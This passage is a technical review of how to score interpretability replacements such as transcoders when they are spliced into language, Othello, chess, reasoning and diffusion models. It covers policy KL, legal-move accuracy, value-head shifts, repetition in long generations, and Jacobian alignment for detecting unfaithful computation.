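The Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons, including at the low L0 values that keep an attribution graph readable. Shabalin and Piotrowski classify the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, so the transcoders' higher scores are consistent with the neurons' lower KL. For someone tracing how one feature affects another, a higher replacement score may be more useful than a closer match to the original model's output.

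Transcoder features are also better than neurons at detecting particular word pairs, such as "social security" or "prime factors". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a classifier to distinguish passages containing the full pair from passages containing only one of its words. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With one unit from the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.988 for transcoder features and 0.891 for neurons. With eight units the gap nearly disappeared, at 0.996 against 0.991, so the information is present in the neurons but spread over several of them.

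The passage that activated the chosen unit most strongly contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, this figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder but 2.6% for an ordinary one with a similar AUC, so the advantage depends heavily on the training method. On 113 broader tasks, such as detecting sentiment or programming languages, single neurons did better overall. In Gemma 3 4B, they did better on 70 tasks, worse on 18 and equally well on the rest.

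To test readability, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages for each of two units and asked which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but transcoder features were easier when the passages came from the full range. A neuron with a clear meaning when it is strongly active can respond to less related things when it is weakly active.

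Even the strongest activations of some neurons are ambiguous. One neuron in Gemma 3 4B activates strongly on both "red" and "transparent". A transcoder feature combines this neuron with a neuron for colours and small amounts of two others, and the feature's strongest activations are all on "red".

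## Othello and chess networks: move policy, legal moves and predicted result

When a splice changes a language model's prediction, it's often unclear whether the new prediction is wrong, because many continuations of a text are acceptable. Board games give a clearer test because the rules determine which moves are legal in each position. A game network also chooses from a fixed and fairly short list of moves. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) uses 1,880 possible moves, compared with the 256,000 tokens in Gemma-7B's vocabulary. Many game networks also have a second output, the value head, which predicts whether the player to move will win, draw or lose. A splice can change this prediction without changing the move.

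### Scores for a game network

A game network's policy is its probability distribution over moves. Since programs normally discard illegal moves before choosing one, the most relevant KL divergence covers only the legal ones. If $p_m$ and $q_m$ are the original and spliced probabilities of move $m$, each rescaled to add up to 1 over the legal moves, the policy KL is

$$\text{KL}_{\text{legal}} = \sum_{m\ \text{legal}} p_m \ln \frac{p_m}{q_m}.$$

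Top-move agreement is the share of positions in which both networks rank the same legal move first.

Legal-move accuracy measures how well a network separates legal moves from illegal ones. In a position with $k$ legal moves, researchers take the network's $k$ most probable moves and calculate the share that are legal. The score does not depend on how the network ranks the legal moves among themselves. Suppose the original network gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to the three legal moves in a position. A splice that changes these to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 still has a legal-move accuracy of 100%, but its policy KL is 1.17 nats and it plays a different move.

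The KL over all moves, legal and illegal, separates into three parts:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{all}} = \text{KL}_{\text{split}} + L\,\text{KL}_{\text{legal}} + (1 - L)\,\text{KL}_{\text{illegal}}.$$

Here $L$ is the total probability that the original network gives to legal moves, and $\text{KL}_{\text{split}}$ compares how the two networks divide their probability between legal and illegal moves. A network that has learned the rules well has an $L$ close to 1, so nearly all of a splice's effect is in the first two terms. Legal-move accuracy is a rough check on the first term and doesn't measure the second.

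For the value head, the usual summary is the expected score, which counts a draw as half a win:

$$E = P(\text{win}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{draw}).$$

The shift in expected score is the spliced network's $E$ minus the original's. Researchers should average its absolute value, because positive and negative shifts would otherwise cancel.

### One MLP replaced in an Othello network

In Othello, a player must place a piece so that it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour. In the UCLA master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on about 5.7 million games on a 6×6 board. The network saw only the sequence of moves, so it had to learn the rules, but it had no strategy to learn because the players chose their moves at random. Its legal-move accuracy was 99.62%.

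Zhang trained a separate transcoder for each of the six MLPs. Each has 8,192 features, of which only 543 to 3,151 ever activate. Zhang trained them end to end, with the rest of the network frozen, on the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the number of active features. The loss had no term for matching the MLP's output. Zhang also trained an SAE in the same way on the residual stream after each layer.

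With any one of these 12 replacements in the network, legal-move accuracy was between 99.29% and about 99.6%. The worst replacement lowered accuracy by only 0.33 percentage points, but this nearly doubled the share of the network's chosen moves that were illegal, from 0.38% to 0.71%. Some poor replacements do lower accuracy more clearly. With a different optimizer setting, too many features stopped activating and average accuracy fell to about 98.4%.

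Zhang calls the reconstruction near-perfect and concludes that any features without a simple meaning reflect the original network, not poor training of the transcoders. A short set of rules about the board and the moves played predicted 58.1% of the transcoder features in the first layer almost perfectly, but only 1.8% of those in the last layer.

High legal-move accuracy is weak support for that conclusion. The thesis doesn't report how closely the transcoders match the MLP outputs, and end-to-end training doesn't require a close match, as Braun and colleagues found with their SAEs. In the last layer of Zhang's network, an average of 228 transcoder features are active on each token, although the MLP's output has only 128 dimensions. That isn't very sparse, so the training method could be part of why so few of the features are easy to interpret.

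### What the legality score leaves out

Legal-move accuracy can miss substantial probability on illegal moves, as it does in one position from the game that Zhang uses for intervention experiments. After three moves, only two moves are legal. Before Zhang changed any features, the network gave those two moves a total probability of 75.1% and gave another 19.6% to a square that a player had occupied one move earlier.

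In another experiment at the same point in the game, one of the legal moves had a probability of 40.5%. If both experiments started from the same predictions, the other legal move had about 34.6%. The network's two most probable moves would then both be legal, and its legal-move accuracy would be 100% even though it put a quarter of its probability on illegal moves. Zhang doesn't specify whether these predictions come from the original network or from one with a transcoder already spliced in. If the transcoder caused the error, legal-move accuracy would not have revealed it.

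When Zhang set one feature in the second layer to zero, the probability of a legal move rose from 75.1% to 91.4%. This made the network better at Othello but changed its predictions, so a similar change would count against a replacement meant to reproduce the original predictions.

The training objective has a similar effect. Zhang's transcoders were trained to predict the next move in the data, which was a random legal move, so giving all legal moves equal probability minimizes the loss. If the original network prefers some legal moves to others, a transcoder can lower its loss by removing that preference. The policy KL from the original would measure this change, but the thesis reports no KL.

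It also doesn't include a run with an MLP set to zero, so it's unclear how much each transcoder contributes to the 99.3% to 99.6%. Other layers may make up for some missing information. Zhang found that zeroing the features for an opponent's piece on one square had almost no effect in the third and fourth layers. In the fifth, the same change raised the probability of one move from 0.02% to 7.37%. That move would be legal only if the piece weren't there.

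Zhang tested smaller transcoders by removing the features that activated least often. In the second layer, 205 of the 820 working features were enough to keep the accuracy at 99.50%. The other 615 may have been redundant, or they may have affected the probabilities of legal moves without changing which moves ranked highest. Comparing the KL divergence before and after pruning would distinguish these possibilities. A stricter test would also replace all six MLPs together, since Zhang trained and tested each transcoder separately.

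### Chess transcoders without a spliced score

Chess networks assign higher probability to some legal moves than to others, so policy KL matters more for them than for Othello networks trained on random games. Researchers have trained transcoders on strong chess networks, but no published test appears to splice one into the network and report policy KL, top-move agreement and the shift in predicted result, with identity and zero-ablation runs for comparison.

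*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as its tokens. One version, Maia-3, predicts human moves and has policy and value heads. To study its features, the team trained a cross-layer transcoder on the fourth and fifth MLPs of an earlier checkpoint. The transcoder had a mean squared error of 1.6% and a sparsity of 0.90. The training details include no score for the network with the transcoder in place of those MLPs.

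The 1.6% error is an average over all the squares, so the error on a single square could be much larger. One square is 1.6% of a chessboard, so a transcoder could have roughly this average error if it reproduced 63 squares perfectly and did no better than the mean on the last one. That could matter a great deal, because Maia-3 calculates the logit of an ordinary move from the final vectors of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. The average error may also be low because the transcoder uses many features. If a sparsity of 0.90 means that 90% of the activations are zero, about 800 of its 8,192 features are active on each square.

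In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) train sparse replacements for both the attention layers and the MLPs of BT4, a 15-layer network from the open-source chess project Leela Chess Zero. Each replacement has 16,384 features, with 30 active per square. The replacements explain more than 60% of the variance in the outputs they copy, and the average length of the error is less than 30% of the average length of the output. The second figure can look better than the first because a replacement can improve it just by reproducing the mean output.

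Lin and colleagues measure how features affect the policy by adding or subtracting them in the original network. Their results for single features therefore don't depend on whether a fully spliced network would play like BT4. The results also don't show how well all the features together would preserve BT4's play.

The policy KL would be useful to know even if it were small. Monroe and colleagues compared two ways of representing position in a small chess network. The better one had a policy loss of 0.330 nats, compared with 0.363 for the other, and played 83 points stronger on Elo, the standard rating scale for chess players. Its value loss was also slightly lower, so the policy may not account for the whole difference in strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a new design for the policy head improved the fit by a similar amount, 0.030 nats. A splice that increased the policy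 loss by 0.03 nats might therefore undo an improvement that chess programmers would consider worthwhile.

### Zeroing the later layers of Leela

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, report chess experiments close to zero ablation. They ran another 15-layer Leela network up to a chosen layer, set the outputs of all later attention and MLP sublayers to zero, and read the policy. They kept the later normalization steps, but without their constant terms. The table shows how well the resulting networks played when they always chose their top move.

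| Layers left active | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 351 |
| First 6 | 993 |
| First 11 | 1082 |
| First 13 | 1356 |
| First 14 | 1670 |
| All 15 | 2268 |

Zeroing only the last layer caused a drop of about 600 points. The shortened networks' move rankings had almost no correlation with the full network's until the late layers, but the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out it is, stayed roughly constant. The shortened networks were therefore about as decisive as the full one but preferred different moves. The probability of the top move is a poor measure of fidelity because it can stay the same when the top move changes.

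Sandmann and colleagues also found 8,648 puzzles that the network solves at an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output. In 63.4% of them, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention, so the last MLP displaces it. If a transcoder replaced this MLP without reproducing that effect, the network would solve more puzzles than the original.

A poor copy of the last MLP could improve the training loss as well as the puzzle score. Leela's policy learns to match the moves that a search program considers most, and on these puzzles the search gives the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. In 77.5% of the puzzles, removing the last layer brings the policy closer to the search result.

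Newly solved and newly failed puzzles also cancel out in the accuracy figure. In one experiment, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations at the second-to-last layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. Of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Its accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points, but at least 648 of its answers had changed.

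### The same move with a different predicted result

Policy and value can disagree even in an unaltered network. On 97.0% of the puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong, its value head estimates a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy chooses. The value head therefore has to be tested separately from the policy.

The invented position below has three legal moves. The identity run gives the same results as the original.

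| | Original | Splice | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.62, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.60, 0.26, 0.14 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 |
| Policy KL (nats) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| Same top move | yes | yes | no |
| Win, draw, loss | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 |
| Expected score | 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.525 |

The original network's expected score is $0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70$, and the spliced network's is $0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575$. On the Elo scale, these correspond to advantages of about 147 and 53 points. The splice leaves the top move unchanged and avoids more than 99% of the damage that zeroing does to the policy, but only 29% of the damage to the expected score.

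This can happen because the two heads use the board differently. In Maia-3, the policy compares moves with one another, so an error that raises every move's logit equally has no effect on it. The value head averages the vectors of all 64 squares before predicting the result, and averaging does not remove an error shared by every square. Omitting some of BT4's features could produce such an error. For example, Lin and colleagues describe one in the last layer that tends to activate across the whole board when the network predicts a win. A transcoder that left it out might lower the predicted result without changing which move the network ranks highest.

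Whether the shift affects play depends on how the program uses the network. A program that plays the policy's top move would play the same move as before. Monroe and colleagues also tested a program that tries every legal move and picks the one with the best predicted result. It was rated 2466, compared with 2374 for playing the same network's top policy move. A splice that lowered every predicted result equally would not change this program's moves, but one that changed them unevenly could. Leela's usual search uses both heads, so errors in either could affect it.

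The expected score can stay the same even when the forecast changes. A forecast of 0.45 for a win, 0.50 for a draw and 0.05 for a loss gives an expected score of 0.70, and so does a forecast of 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25. The second describes a much riskier position, and its KL divergence from the first is 0.56 nats. Researchers can detect such changes by reporting the KL divergence over the three outcomes alongside the shift in expected score.

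A shift in the predicted result also needs a control before anyone attributes it to a particular concept. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies how a chess transformer represents pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king. Changing activations along a pin direction altered the network's predicted values, but control experiments, including one with a placebo direction, weakened the case that the effect was specific to pins. For a spliced transcoder, a useful control would be random errors of the same size as the transcoder's own, like Gurnee's.

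### When several moves are nearly tied

As with language models, top-move agreement is noisy when the original network gives its top moves similar probabilities. At the start of an Othello game, the four legal moves are equivalent by symmetry, so a perfect model of random play would give each a probability of 25%. Rounding errors or small flaws in training would decide which move ranked first, so two excellent copies could easily disagree for reasons unrelated to how well they had learned the rules.

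Lin and colleagues describe a chess position in which BT4 gives its three leading moves probabilities of 35.8%, 28.8% and 26.1%. The logits of the first two differ by 0.22. If a splice changed that difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, the two moves would swap places about 14% of the time. If one move were nine times as probable as the other, the difference would be 2.2, and the same splice would almost never reverse them.

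The top two moves in this position could swap places after a tiny change in their probabilities or a very large one. If the splice moved 4.8 percentage points from the first move to the second, the second would become the most likely at a KL of about 0.007 nats. When Lin and colleagues zeroed a single feature that detects the player's own pawn on one square, the second move also became the most likely, but its probability rose to 90.6%. The KL in that case is about 2.1 nats, counting all the less likely moves as one.

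Moves that are nearly tied in the policy can differ in quality. In this position, BT4 ranks an immediate checkmate second, behind a move that doesn't mate. A splice that reversed the two moves would play the checkmate, but it would be a worse copy of BT4 and would remove the mistake that Lin and colleagues wanted to explain.

Networks that imitate people probably have many near-ties between their top moves, because different players choose different moves in the same position. Maia-3 predicts the human move only 57.1% of the time. Reporting agreement separately for close and clear decisions would make the score easier to interpret. Lin and colleagues sort positions this way for another purpose, calling the network "confused" when its top two moves are within 20 percentage points and "confident" when they are at least 80 apart.

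## Reasoning models and image generators: errors over many steps

Most of the language-model tests described so far run both models over the same fixed text. When a language model writes, however, each token it chooses becomes part of its input. Image generators also reuse their own output, building a picture over several passes that each start from the result of the last. In both cases, a small error at one step can change every later step, and errors can also build up through the layers within a single pass.

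### How often two texts stay identical

Suppose a spliced model chooses the same token as the original 99% of the time, independently at each position. The probability that the two models write the same 500 tokens is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7%. After the first disagreement they are reading different texts, and a score measured on shared text no longer describes them well.

Real disagreements aren't independent, because some passages are harder than others. If half of all responses had no disagreements and the other half had them on 2% of tokens, average agreement would still be 99%, but about half of the responses would be identical.

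Top-1 agreement is also the right measure only if both models always choose their most likely token, and reasoning models usually sample instead. If two models give token $i$ probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, they sample the same token with a probability of at most $\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$, however closely researchers match the random draws. In the earlier three-token example, top-1 agreement ranks splice B above splice A, because B kept the same top token while A swapped two nearly equal probabilities. But B gave that token far too high a probability, so its maximum chance of matching the original model's sampled token is 60%, compared with 95% for A.

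KL divergence has the advantage that it adds up over a text. The KL between the two models' distributions over whole texts is

$$\text{KL}_{\text{text}} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}_t\right],$$

where $\text{KL}_t$ is the divergence at position $t$ and the average runs over texts that the original model writes. This holds without any assumption of independence. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token text has a KL of 5 nats, so the spliced model typically gives the original's text about 1/150 of the probability that the original does. But the sum covers only contexts that the original produces. It can miss what the spliced model does after its own text has gone somewhere the original would almost never go, such as into an endless repetition.

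The two models can reach the same final answer through different texts. They may word a step differently, or one may make a mistake and correct it later. If the models disagreed on 1% of tokens and only one disagreement in 50 changed the final answer, the answer would stay the same over a 500-token response with probability $0.9998^{500}$, or about 90%. Over 5,000 tokens this falls to 37%, so keeping the same answer in a long response requires either fewer harmful disagreements or a model that can recover from them.

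### An adapter for the effects of reasoning training

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* tests both single predictions and full responses. It studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to learn how reasoning training changed the MLPs of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model was trained on 800,000 samples from the larger DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning before it answers.

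An ordinary transcoder would have to reproduce everything an MLP does. A transcoder adapter runs beside the base model's MLP and supplies only the difference:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x).$$

Each of the 28 layers has its own transcoder $T$ with 8,192 features. Attention and everything else come from the target model. The difference is much easier to approximate than a whole MLP. The five adapters in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* average between 0.1 and 10 active features per layer on each token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical full reconstructions. At 0.1, fewer than three features are active on average across all 28 layers.

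The researchers trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts, about 380 million tokens, from a third model, QwQ-32B. The training loss combines the KL from the target's output, the error in the residual stream, a sparsity penalty and the bridging loss. To compute the bridging loss, they picked a layer at random, ran one model up to that layer and the other from there on, in both orders, and measured the KL from the target. This discourages adapters at later layers from merely correcting the errors of earlier ones, as some of Goodfire's transcoders did. Replacing only some of the target's layers always gave a lower KL than replacing all of them.

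### Reference runs for an adapter

The identity run is the target model with its own MLPs. The counterpart of zero ablation is a hybrid with the target's attention and the base model's MLPs, because that is the model left when the adapters output zero. The base model itself also has different attention weights and embeddings from the target. The researchers tested both the hybrid and the base model.

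The hybrid might have done badly only because its parts didn't fit together, so the researchers also refitted its normalisation weights. This raised its average benchmark accuracy only from 29.4% to 29.9%. They then fine-tuned the hybrid's MLPs directly to match the target's output, to estimate how close an approximation could get without the target's original training data.

The single-token scores come from 5 million tokens of text generated by the target. The table combines these scores with the share of full responses that broke down into repetition.

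| Model | Different top token from the target | Degenerate responses, average of four benchmarks | Degenerate responses, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (identity) | 0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Densest adapter | 9.2% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Sparsest adapter | 13.6% | 12.0% | 26.7% |
| Hybrid (adapter output zero) | 28.5% | 31.6% | 44.3% |
| Base model | 39.2% | – | – |

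The densest adapter removes 68% of the disagreements when the hybrid is the baseline and 77% when the base model is. The 77% includes improvements that come from the target's attention and embeddings rather than from the adapter.

A disagreement rate of 9.2% still looks too high for long texts. If disagreements were independent, the first would come after about ten tokens on average, and a 4,000-token response would contain about 370 of them.

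### Letting the model write its own answer

The researchers then had the models write full answers to three sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025) and to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. Their responses were as long as the target's, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 to 13,000 on AIME, while the hybrid's responses averaged only about 1,000 tokens on MATH-500 and 1,700 on AIME. On AIME, the hybrid solved 5% of the problems and an adapter with 1.4 active features per layer solved 26%.

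Most of the token disagreements must therefore be harmless, or the model must recover from them. The fine-tuned MLPs fell short of the target's accuracy by a similar amount, so the researchers attribute the gap to differences in training data, not to the adapters' sparsity.

Because the models sampled their tokens, even two runs of the target would produce different texts. It therefore makes more sense to compare average accuracy and length than to check whether the texts match, but these averages don't show whether the adapter and the target solve the same problems. The base model was also tested differently, with worked examples in its prompt and no random sampling, so part of the measured gain may come from the change of method.

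Single-token scores are most misleading about repetition. The densest adapter and the fine-tuned MLPs differ by only 0.7 percentage points in top-token disagreement, yet the adapter's responses degenerate into repetition almost three times as often. A score on the target's own text can't detect this well because the target almost never writes repetitive text.

Accuracy also fails to reflect much of the problem. The researchers counted a response as degenerate when one repeated phrase of up to five tokens filled more than a quarter of a 200-token window. They cut the response off there but still looked for an answer in the preceding text. Accuracy varied much less between adapters than degeneration did, perhaps because the models mostly degenerated on problems they would have failed anyway.

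### Replacing MLPs while an image forms

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, spliced transcoders into diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. These models work on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. In simplified form, each step moves the latent $x_k$ in a direction $v$ that the network predicts:

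$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h_k\,v(x_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the size of the step. If the spliced network's prediction is off by $e_k$, the difference $\delta_k$ between the two latents grows or shrinks according to

$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + h_k e_k + h_k\left[v(x_k + \delta_k) - v(x_k)\right].$$

The last term is the original network's own reaction to a changed latent, which can amplify the error or correct it.

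More steps don't necessarily increase an image generator's total error, because each step is then smaller. If the prediction error were the same at every step and the last term were negligible, the total would be the same after 4 steps as after 50. In text generation, though, every extra token is another chance for the modified model to choose a different token than the original would.

The main experiments use FLUX.1[schnell], an open model from Black Forest Labs that needs only four steps. It processes the prompt and the image in two separate streams for 19 blocks, then together for another 38. Mazur and colleagues replaced both streams' MLPs in the first 16 blocks with 32 transcoders and left the rest of the network unchanged. The same transcoders are used at every step, and each receives the current noise level as an extra input. When the researchers removed this input, the error of the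 text transcoder at layer 6 doubled, while the image transcoders' errors hardly changed.

The transcoders for the text stream left at most about 1% of the variance unexplained, and those for the image stream left 4% to 30%. These errors could build up over 16 layers and four steps, so the researchers also compared finished images.

### What replaces KL and top-1 agreement

An image model has no list of tokens to choose from, so KL and top-1 agreement don't carry over directly. Squared error is the closest relative of KL. If two models drew their next latent from normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate and means that differ by $\Delta$, the KL would be

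$$\text{KL} = \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For images, a rough counterpart to top-1 agreement is agreement on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the requested object appears and what colour it is.

For the replacement test, Mazur and colleagues measured cosine similarity and mean squared error between the final latents, before decoding. They used the same 512 prompts and seeds (which fix the starting noise) for FLUX.1[schnell], the slower FLUX.1[dev] and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

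| Model | Steps | Active features, image stream | Variance unexplained, image stream | Mean latent cosine | Mean latent squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 4 | 82–605 | 4–30% | 0.784 | 0.479 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 50 | 137–584 | 4–23% | 0.838 | 0.481 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 40 | 867–2,986 | 1.3–6.2% | 0.922 | 0.191 |

FLUX.1[dev] has a higher cosine similarity than the four-step model but nearly the same squared error. If both latents in a pair have a mean squared value of $r^2$, their squared error is $2r^2(1 - \cos)$, so the two results are consistent if FLUX.1[dev]'s latents have a mean square about a third larger than the four-step model's. Squared error alone is therefore not comparable across models.

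Mazur and colleagues show ten pairs of pictures from FLUX.1[schnell] but give no score for the decoded images. In these pairs, the replacement model keeps the composition, object positions and general style but changes textures, small objects and sharp edges.

### How much of the difference is rounding

To put the latent scores in context, the researchers did a near-identity run. They built a local replacement model for a single step, with frozen attention and error terms, so that only rounding could change the result. Using it at the last step of FLUX.1[schnell] gave a squared error of 0.00008 in the final latent. Using it at the first step gave a squared error of 0.025 and a cosine similarity of 0.985. The squared error was more than 300 times as large because the three ordinary steps that followed amplified the rounding error.

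In Stable Diffusion, the same rounding test at the first step gave a cosine similarity of 0.960. This drop from 1 was about half the drop caused by replacing all 32 MLPs at all 40 steps. In FLUX.1[schnell], the corresponding share was 7%. Part of the difference between Stable Diffusion's latents may have little to do with the transcoders' accuracy.

The evaluation includes neither a run with the 32 MLPs set to zero nor a similarity score for unrelated images. Two latents may be similar just because they share the starting noise and the 41 untouched blocks of FLUX.1[schnell]. Comparing latents from different prompts with the same noise would show how much similarity remains when the images depict different things.

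Stable Diffusion's transcoders also aren't necessarily better for explaining the model, despite their higher similarity. Their dictionaries are half the size of FLUX's, but up to five times as many features are active at the top of the range. The researchers used the same sparsity penalty for both models, and it has less effect on Stable Diffusion because its feature activations are about a tenth as large.

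They also removed features from the original networks and compared the effects with the predictions of attribution graphs. The median rank correlation was 0.57 for Stable Diffusion, 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.69 for image features in FLUX.1[schnell]. Ranking the models by latent similarity gives the reverse order, though the graphs for FLUX.1[schnell] came from a different set of targets.

### When the result stays the same but the behaviour changes

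A large change in how a model reaches its answers may not show up in its benchmark score. Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with words such as "wait". The researchers traced this behavior to 5,623 of the adapter's 229,000 features. Most of these features promote hesitation words, and the rest respond to fixed formatting in the prompt.

Removing these features lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and shortened the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME. Removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect on response length and hesitation.

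Single-token scores could also easily miss this change. If the only altered predictions were the five missing "waits" in every 1,000 tokens, top-1 agreement would fall by half a percentage point. Response length makes the difference obvious. In the target itself, suppressing the features at half strength shortened the responses and slightly reduced accuracy, while suppressing them at full strength made the output incoherent.

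Very different changes can also produce similar gains in accuracy. Ward, Riechers and Shai added a rank-1 LoRA, a minimal addition to a model's weights, to the larger Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning-benchmark performance of full fine-tuning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* builds hybrid models from vectors that trigger particular kinds of reasoning and a classifier that determines when to apply them. It also judges these models by how much performance they recover. A recovery score doesn't show which method is closer to what reasoning training does.

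In image generation, the timing of an error matters as much as its size. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed text features for "cat" during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72.2% of the images. Suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none of 36 images. Two transcoders could therefore have the same average error over all four steps even if one lost the cat because its errors came early and the other kept it because its errors came late.

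This difference is visible in the final image, but simple labels miss finer differences. In one control experiment, the researchers replaced an MLP with a transcoder at every step and suppressed two unimportant features. The annotator marked all 85 images as unchanged. This suggests that a single transcoder does little visible harm, although a label for a picture's main contents could miss altered textures.

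The labels also depend on who assigns them. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed features for things associated with baseball. Human annotators judged that 87.5% of the images still had a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat. A vision-language model given the same images and instructions assigned that label to 37.5% and labelled many of the rest as showing a clear bat. To score a replacement this way, researchers would need the same rater for every image, and an identity run to measure how often that rater reports a difference when nothing has changed.

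## Matching outputs produced by a different computation

Two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods, so comparing their outputs won't show which method either one uses. Similarly, an interpretable replacement can match an MLP's outputs while computing them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this on a task simple enough to check by hand and tests a possible remedy. He calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

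Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains. If its features are clear and reconstruct the activation, that description is sound, even if it makes the later computation hard to follow. A transcoder describes how an MLP computes its output from its input. It can have clear features and a low error but compute the output differently from the MLP, in which case the two may give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

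### A feature for one repeated input

The original layer in Olah's task returns the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the original neurons almost exactly.

Olah then replaced 5% of the training inputs with one repeated point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The original layer has no special treatment for $p$, but the transcoder developed a "datapoint feature" that adds

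$$p\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned constants. This feature activates on $p$ and writes $p$. The transcoder still had separate features for the first three coordinates, but their input directions had rotated so that they no longer activated on $p$.

Using the datapoint feature lowers the sparsity penalty. Copying the original neurons takes three active features on $p$, while the datapoint feature produces the same output alone. Olah used a tanh penalty, as Anthropic did for its cross-layer transcoders, so each strongly active feature adds about the same amount. The penalty on $p$ therefore falls by about two thirds. Since $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the average L0 falls by about 0.1. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed.

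Language models probably memorise some of their training data, and a transcoder should have features for that memorised data. The datapoint feature is wrong here because the transcoder memorised something that the original layer didn't.

### An input that exposes the difference

In a simplified version with only three coordinates, the outputs can match exactly on the training inputs. Every training input is either $p = (1, 1, 1)$ or has one coordinate between 0 and 1 and the other two equal to 0. The original layer returns all of these inputs unchanged, and so does a replacement with the datapoint feature $p\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and three rotated features, one per coordinate, such as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ for the first.

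| Input | In the training data | Original output | Replacement output | Active features in the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | yes | (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | yes | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | no | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | no | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

If this layer were part of a language model, later layers would receive identical vectors on all the training data, so the KL divergence would be zero and top-1 agreement would be 100%. Testing on new text from the same source wouldn't reveal the difference, because it would contain the same kinds of input. But on (1, 1, 0), the replacement loses the whole output. If the network used these three numbers as the logits of three tokens, the KL would be 0.08 nats.

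Olah's real training data also include negative values and inputs with several active coordinates. Rotated features like these can't match the original exactly on all such inputs, but if the errors occur on few inputs, they barely affect an average.

### Comparing how outputs respond to inputs

Olah's remedy is to compare the Jacobians of the original layer and the transcoder. A layer's Jacobian at a given input is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. At $p$, each of the original layer's outputs depends only on the corresponding input. In the transcoder, each of the first three outputs depends on all three inputs, because the datapoint feature produces all three outputs.

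For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum over the active neurons of each neuron's output weights times its input weights. Olah sees the Jacobian as a standard form of the weights. Comparing the weights directly is harder because reordering neurons or rescaling their weights can leave the function unchanged.

Jacobian alignment measures how similar two Jacobians are by treating each as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity. For matrices $A$ and $B$, this Frobenius cosine similarity is

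$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

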